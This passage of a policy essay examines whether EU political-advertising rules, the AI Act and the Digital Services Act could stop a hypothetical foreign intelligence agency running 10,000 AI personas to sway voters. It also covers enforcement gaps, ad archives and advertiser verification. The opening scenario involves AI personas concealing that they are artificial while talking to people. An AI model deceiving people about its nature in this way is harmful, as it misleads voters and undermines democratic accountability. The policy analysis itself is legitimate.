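Suppose a foreign intelligence agency uses its own staff and software to run 10,000 AI personas. The regulation's labelling rules do not apply, because the posts are free and nobody has sold an advertising service. Its limits on targeting might apply, since they also cover in-house work, but the agency will not ask voters for the consent they require. If the agency hires a marketing firm instead, the posts arguably become political advertising and the firm should label every one. The AI Act would require the personas to reveal that they are artificial when they talk to people, which would defeat their purpose.

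Neither law will therefore stop a concealed campaign while it is running, but both can make it easier to punish people inside the EU who help it, such as influencers who hide payments. This requires a working authority, and Liberties reports that Hungary had none during its election campaign.

It also depends on records. Liberties wants the European archive to include advertisements that platforms have removed or reclassified, because Google deletes advertisements that break its rules from its own archive, so researchers cannot reconstruct what voters saw. The regulation already requires publishers to keep the sponsor and payment details of political advertisements they take down, and a platform that sells such an advertisement by mistake still counts as its publisher. If authorities enforced that duty and required Meta to verify advertisers as Google does, they would have a better chance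 of catching paid front accounts. These measures would not catch personas that buy no advertising, and finding those remains the platforms' task under the Digital Services Act.
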